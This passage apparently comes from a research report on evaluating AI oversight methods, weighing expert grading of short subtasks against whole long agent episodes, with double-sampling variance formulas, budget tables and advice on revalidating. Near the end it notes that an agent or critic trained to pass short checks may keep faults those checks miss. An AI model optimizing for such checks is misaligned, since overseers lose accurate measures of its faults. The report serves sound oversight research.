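Chance errors can also make short results look like better predictors of long results than they are. If each method has its own episodes and the team cuts the subtasks from them, a method that happens to get easy episodes will score well at both lengths. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same problem in online experiments, where it makes short and long results strongly related even when the treatments do nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment at random and take the short results from one half and the long results from the other. An oversight team could split both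 its episodes and its overseers this way.

### A mixed budget

The team could combine short and long grading by having an expert check a short piece of many episodes, then grade a random selection of those episodes in full. The fully graded episodes show how overseers' accuracy on a piece relates to their accuracy on the whole, and the team can use this to adjust its estimate.

Statisticians call this two-phase or double sampling. Ahmed and Bonham, in *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation*, apply it to biomass, combining direct measurements with a second, indirect method. They refer to the statistician William Cochran's 1963 account of the variance of the regression estimator, which is

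Estimate = *ȳ* + *B*(*x̄*(all) − *x̄*(full))

Here *ȳ* is overseers' accuracy on the fully graded episodes, *x̄*(full) is their accuracy on short pieces of those episodes, and *x̄*(all) is their accuracy on short pieces of all the episodes. *B* is the slope that relates accuracy on a piece to accuracy on the whole episode. Suppose overseers judge 62% of 34 fully graded episodes correctly and 74% of the pieces from them, but 68% of the pieces from all 115 episodes. The fully graded episodes were apparently a little easier than average. With a slope of 0.66, the team would lower its estimate from 62% to about 58%.

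The method has almost no transfer bias because the team chooses the fully graded episodes at random. If the pieces are poor predictors, the answer is less precise but not misleading.

Let *R* be the correlation between being right about a piece and being right about the whole episode. If *N* episodes have a graded piece and *n* of them have a full grading, the variance is approximately

s²(1 − *R*²)/*n* + s²*R*²/*N*

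If a full grading costs *a* hours and a short one costs *b*, the best division of the budget gives a lower variance than full grading alone only if

*R*² > 4*ab*/(*a* + *b*)²

With costs of 5 hours and 15 minutes, *R* has to exceed about 0.43. The gain is small just above that level but grows quickly. These are the best divisions of 200 expert hours, which would otherwise cover 40 fully graded episodes:

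| Correlation | Episodes with a graded piece | Episodes graded in full | Reduction in variance | Equivalent number of fully graded episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 115 | 34 | 13% | 46 |
| 0.8 | 184 | 31 | 39% | 66 |
| 0.9 | 253 | 27 | 59% | 99 |

The short score must come from the same episode as the full verdict. Separately written subtasks can't show whether the team happened to pick easy episodes for full grading, so they can't improve the estimate this way.

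High correlations may be hard to achieve. If overseers are right about 80% of pieces and 58% of whole episodes, as in the critic example, the correlation between two yes-or-no scores can't exceed about 0.59, and the variance falls by at most 12%. Averaging several pieces per episode could raise the correlation but would take more expert time. If an expert also needs an hour to become familiar with each episode, a short grading takes 1.25 hours and the correlation threshold rises to 0.80.

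Comparing two methods on the same episodes is even harder, because the relevant correlation is between how much the critic helps on a piece and how much it helps on the whole episode. Each benefit is the difference between two noisy verdicts, so this correlation will usually be lower unless several overseers judge each case.

A score that takes no expert time could be more useful. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) study a weak rater, such as an AI grader, that scores every case and a strong rater that scores only some. They use the weak rater's scores without first estimating a slope, so the weak rater is worth using only if its mean squared error is below *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the variance of the strong rater's scores. They also derive a policy that uses the strong rater more often where the weak rater is likely to be wrong, then reweights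 the results to keep the estimate unbiased. This policy helps most when cases vary widely in difficulty, but the team needs some idea in advance of where the weak rater fails.

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends this approach to several raters with different costs. An oversight team could use it to divide its budget among AI grading of every episode, expert grading of short pieces and expert grading of whole episodes.

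### How to decide from the results

Each strategy would gain support from different results:

| Result | Better use of expert time |
|---|---|
| Methods keep the same order at every length and have similar oversight residuals | Short subtasks for ranking methods, with some long episodes to estimate accuracy |
| The order changes with length, or the residuals vary widely | Long episodes |
| Accuracy on pieces predicts accuracy on the same whole episodes well above the threshold correlation | A mixed budget |
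| Experts find serious faults that no excerpt can contain | Long episodes for discovering faults, even if short subtasks rank methods well |
| The uncertainty is too wide to tell | More methods and overseers on the same graded cases |

More than one of these could be true. For example, pieces might predict which episodes overseers misjudge under each method but still give the wrong ranking of the methods. A mixed budget would work well in that case, because the full gradings correct the estimate for each method separately.

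The first row also depends on which methods the team tested. A study of six critics might show that short subtasks rank critics reliably, but it wouldn't justify using those subtasks to compare a critic with a search tool. Participants in the workshop generally agreed that a surrogate works well only among experiments of the same kind. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking.

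### When a validation expires

Even a successful validation can go out of date, because a new agent or critic may change how accuracy on short subtasks relates to accuracy on long episodes. A newer agent may stop making the simple mistakes that short subtasks contain and fail mainly through assumptions that affect a whole episode. A newer critic may help overseers search long records, whereas the old one only explained short passages.

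The relationship can also break down because people optimize for the short measure. Sigerson and colleagues describe a company that finds that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it will raise activity on day 7 without necessarily keeping users longer. Similarly, developers might train a critic on short subtasks until it is very good at finding the kinds of fault they contain, but no better on long episodes. If they train the agent to pass the same short checks, its remaining faults may be ones those checks can't detect.

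The team should therefore grade some new long episodes whenever the agent or the oversight method changes substantially. A small recheck will reveal only a large failure. If the old relationship predicts 58% accuracy, any result from about 36% to 80% on 20 new episodes would be consistent with it. Combining five such rechecks would narrow this range to roughly 48% to 68%, but only if the relationship stayed the same throughout. The team should also keep these episodes out of training, so that developers can't optimize for them too.
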